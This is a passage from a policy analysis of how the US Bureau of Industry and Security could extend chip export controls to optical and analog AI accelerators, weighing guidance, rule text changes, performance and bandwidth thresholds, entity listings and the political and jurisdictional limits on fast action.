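The quickest fix would be for BIS to publish guidance confirming that TPP counts every multiplication on a chip, however the chip performs it. BIS posted similar guidance on another part of the October 2022 rule in January 2023, less than four months after issuing the rule. Guidance would cost almost nothing, but it would not cover a chip with no digital processor.

BIS would have to change the text to cover that chip. It could restore the 2022 analog clause, or delete the word "digital" and specify a bit length for analog inputs. Restoring the clause would bring back its complicated way of counting operations, which companies found confusing. Either change could also cover harmless devices, such as Tsinghua's ACCEL image sensor, which can only classify images but would be far above the main threshold.

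Telecoms companies would also worry about such a change, because receivers for long-distance fiber mix incoming light with light from a local laser, using the same kind of interference that Ceres uses to multiply. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that it had not meant the chip controls to apply to telecoms equipment or its parts. A performance threshold would exempt most of this equipment. A four-channel receiver handling 100 billion symbols per second on each channel does at most 0.4 trillion multiplications per second, for a TPP of 6.4 at 8 bits. The burden would be far heavier if Commerce listed silicon photonics by name with no threshold, as the 2024 letter could be read to suggest.

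The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is already finding that broad restrictions on optics can be awkward. It is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models of transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. According to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*, the United States is the biggest customer for Chinese photonics, and American AI data centers need these parts. *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips* (Li, 2026) describes an emerging FCC framework that also considers who designed a product's chips and firmware and where those components came from. An export rule that required this much checking would be hard on a company with a few dozen employees.

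A measure based on useful output would avoid most arguments about what counts as an operation. BIS could set a standard task, such as running a reference language model to a given accuracy, and control chips that exceed a certain speed. ACCEL would score zero, and an optical Fourier transform would count only to the extent that it sped up the model. But someone would have to run the test, and a young company would have to pay for it. Software also improves after a sale, so a chip that produced 900 tokens per second when it shipped would exceed a limit of 1,000 if an update made it 20 percent faster. TPP avoids this problem by using theoretical peak speed.

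Bandwidth limits are easier to check, and BIS has a recent precedent in the H20 notice. These limits would cover most optical processors but not analog chips that store a model's weights in their arrays. A limit on interconnect bandwidth would also cover optical links. Lightmatter's Passage M1000 carries about 14 terabytes per second, more than 15 times as much as an H20's links, so BIS would need an exemption for parts that only move data.

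Naming companies is faster than any of these. BIS can send notices to sellers or put buyers on the Entity List, although buyers can set up new subsidiaries. Sellers would find these actions hard to predict. NVIDIA could absorb $5.5 billion in charges over the H20, but a startup that suddenly lost its main foreign customer might not survive, and investors would weigh that risk before investing.

BIS could list a new kind of accelerator under 0Y521, its temporary category for items that no other entry adequately covers. Mayer Brown mentions this compromise for AI models, and it would suit chips as well. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. A listing applies to every seller of the item, so it would be fairer than private letters. It lasts a year unless BIS extends it, which would give BIS time to learn how to measure the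 chip before writing a permanent entry.

### When speed does not help

None of these tools works until officials notice the chip. They would probably notice a commercial chip, because its maker would have to advertise its speed to attract customers. BIS learned about the weaknesses of its 2022 rule from press reports, public comments and intelligence agencies. A chip built for a few customers, or for a closed Chinese program, would be harder to spot, and an agency that has lost experienced staff might not recognize its significance.

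The political will to restrict exports is less reliable than the legal power to do so. Three months after the H20 notice, the administration signaled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the new licensing policy ready 36 days later (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). BIS can loosen a rule as quickly as it tightens one. Optical chips could easily become part of the same bargaining, and officials might decide that selling them to China was better than encouraging Chinese companies to make their own.

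Jurisdiction sets a harder limit, because a notice can cover only items subject to US export rules. However quickly BIS acted, it could not restrict a purely Chinese chip, and it might have to reclassify a European one before sending a notice.

Timing matters because export rules cannot recall chips already sold. By the time BIS restricted the H20, Tencent had already installed some, according to a group quoted by Nellis and Freifeld. The November 2026 rule does cover some hardware after its sale. Data centers outside China that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions. That threat works on operators who want more American chips, but a buyer inside China that expects no further shipments has much less to lose.

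BIS could still stop American companies from sending such a buyer spare parts and software updates. Losing that support might hurt an owner of optical or analog chips more than an owner of GPUs, because optical components need calibration and some analog memory cells drift over time. But a buyer with good engineers, a stock of spares and its own calibration software could keep the machines running for years.
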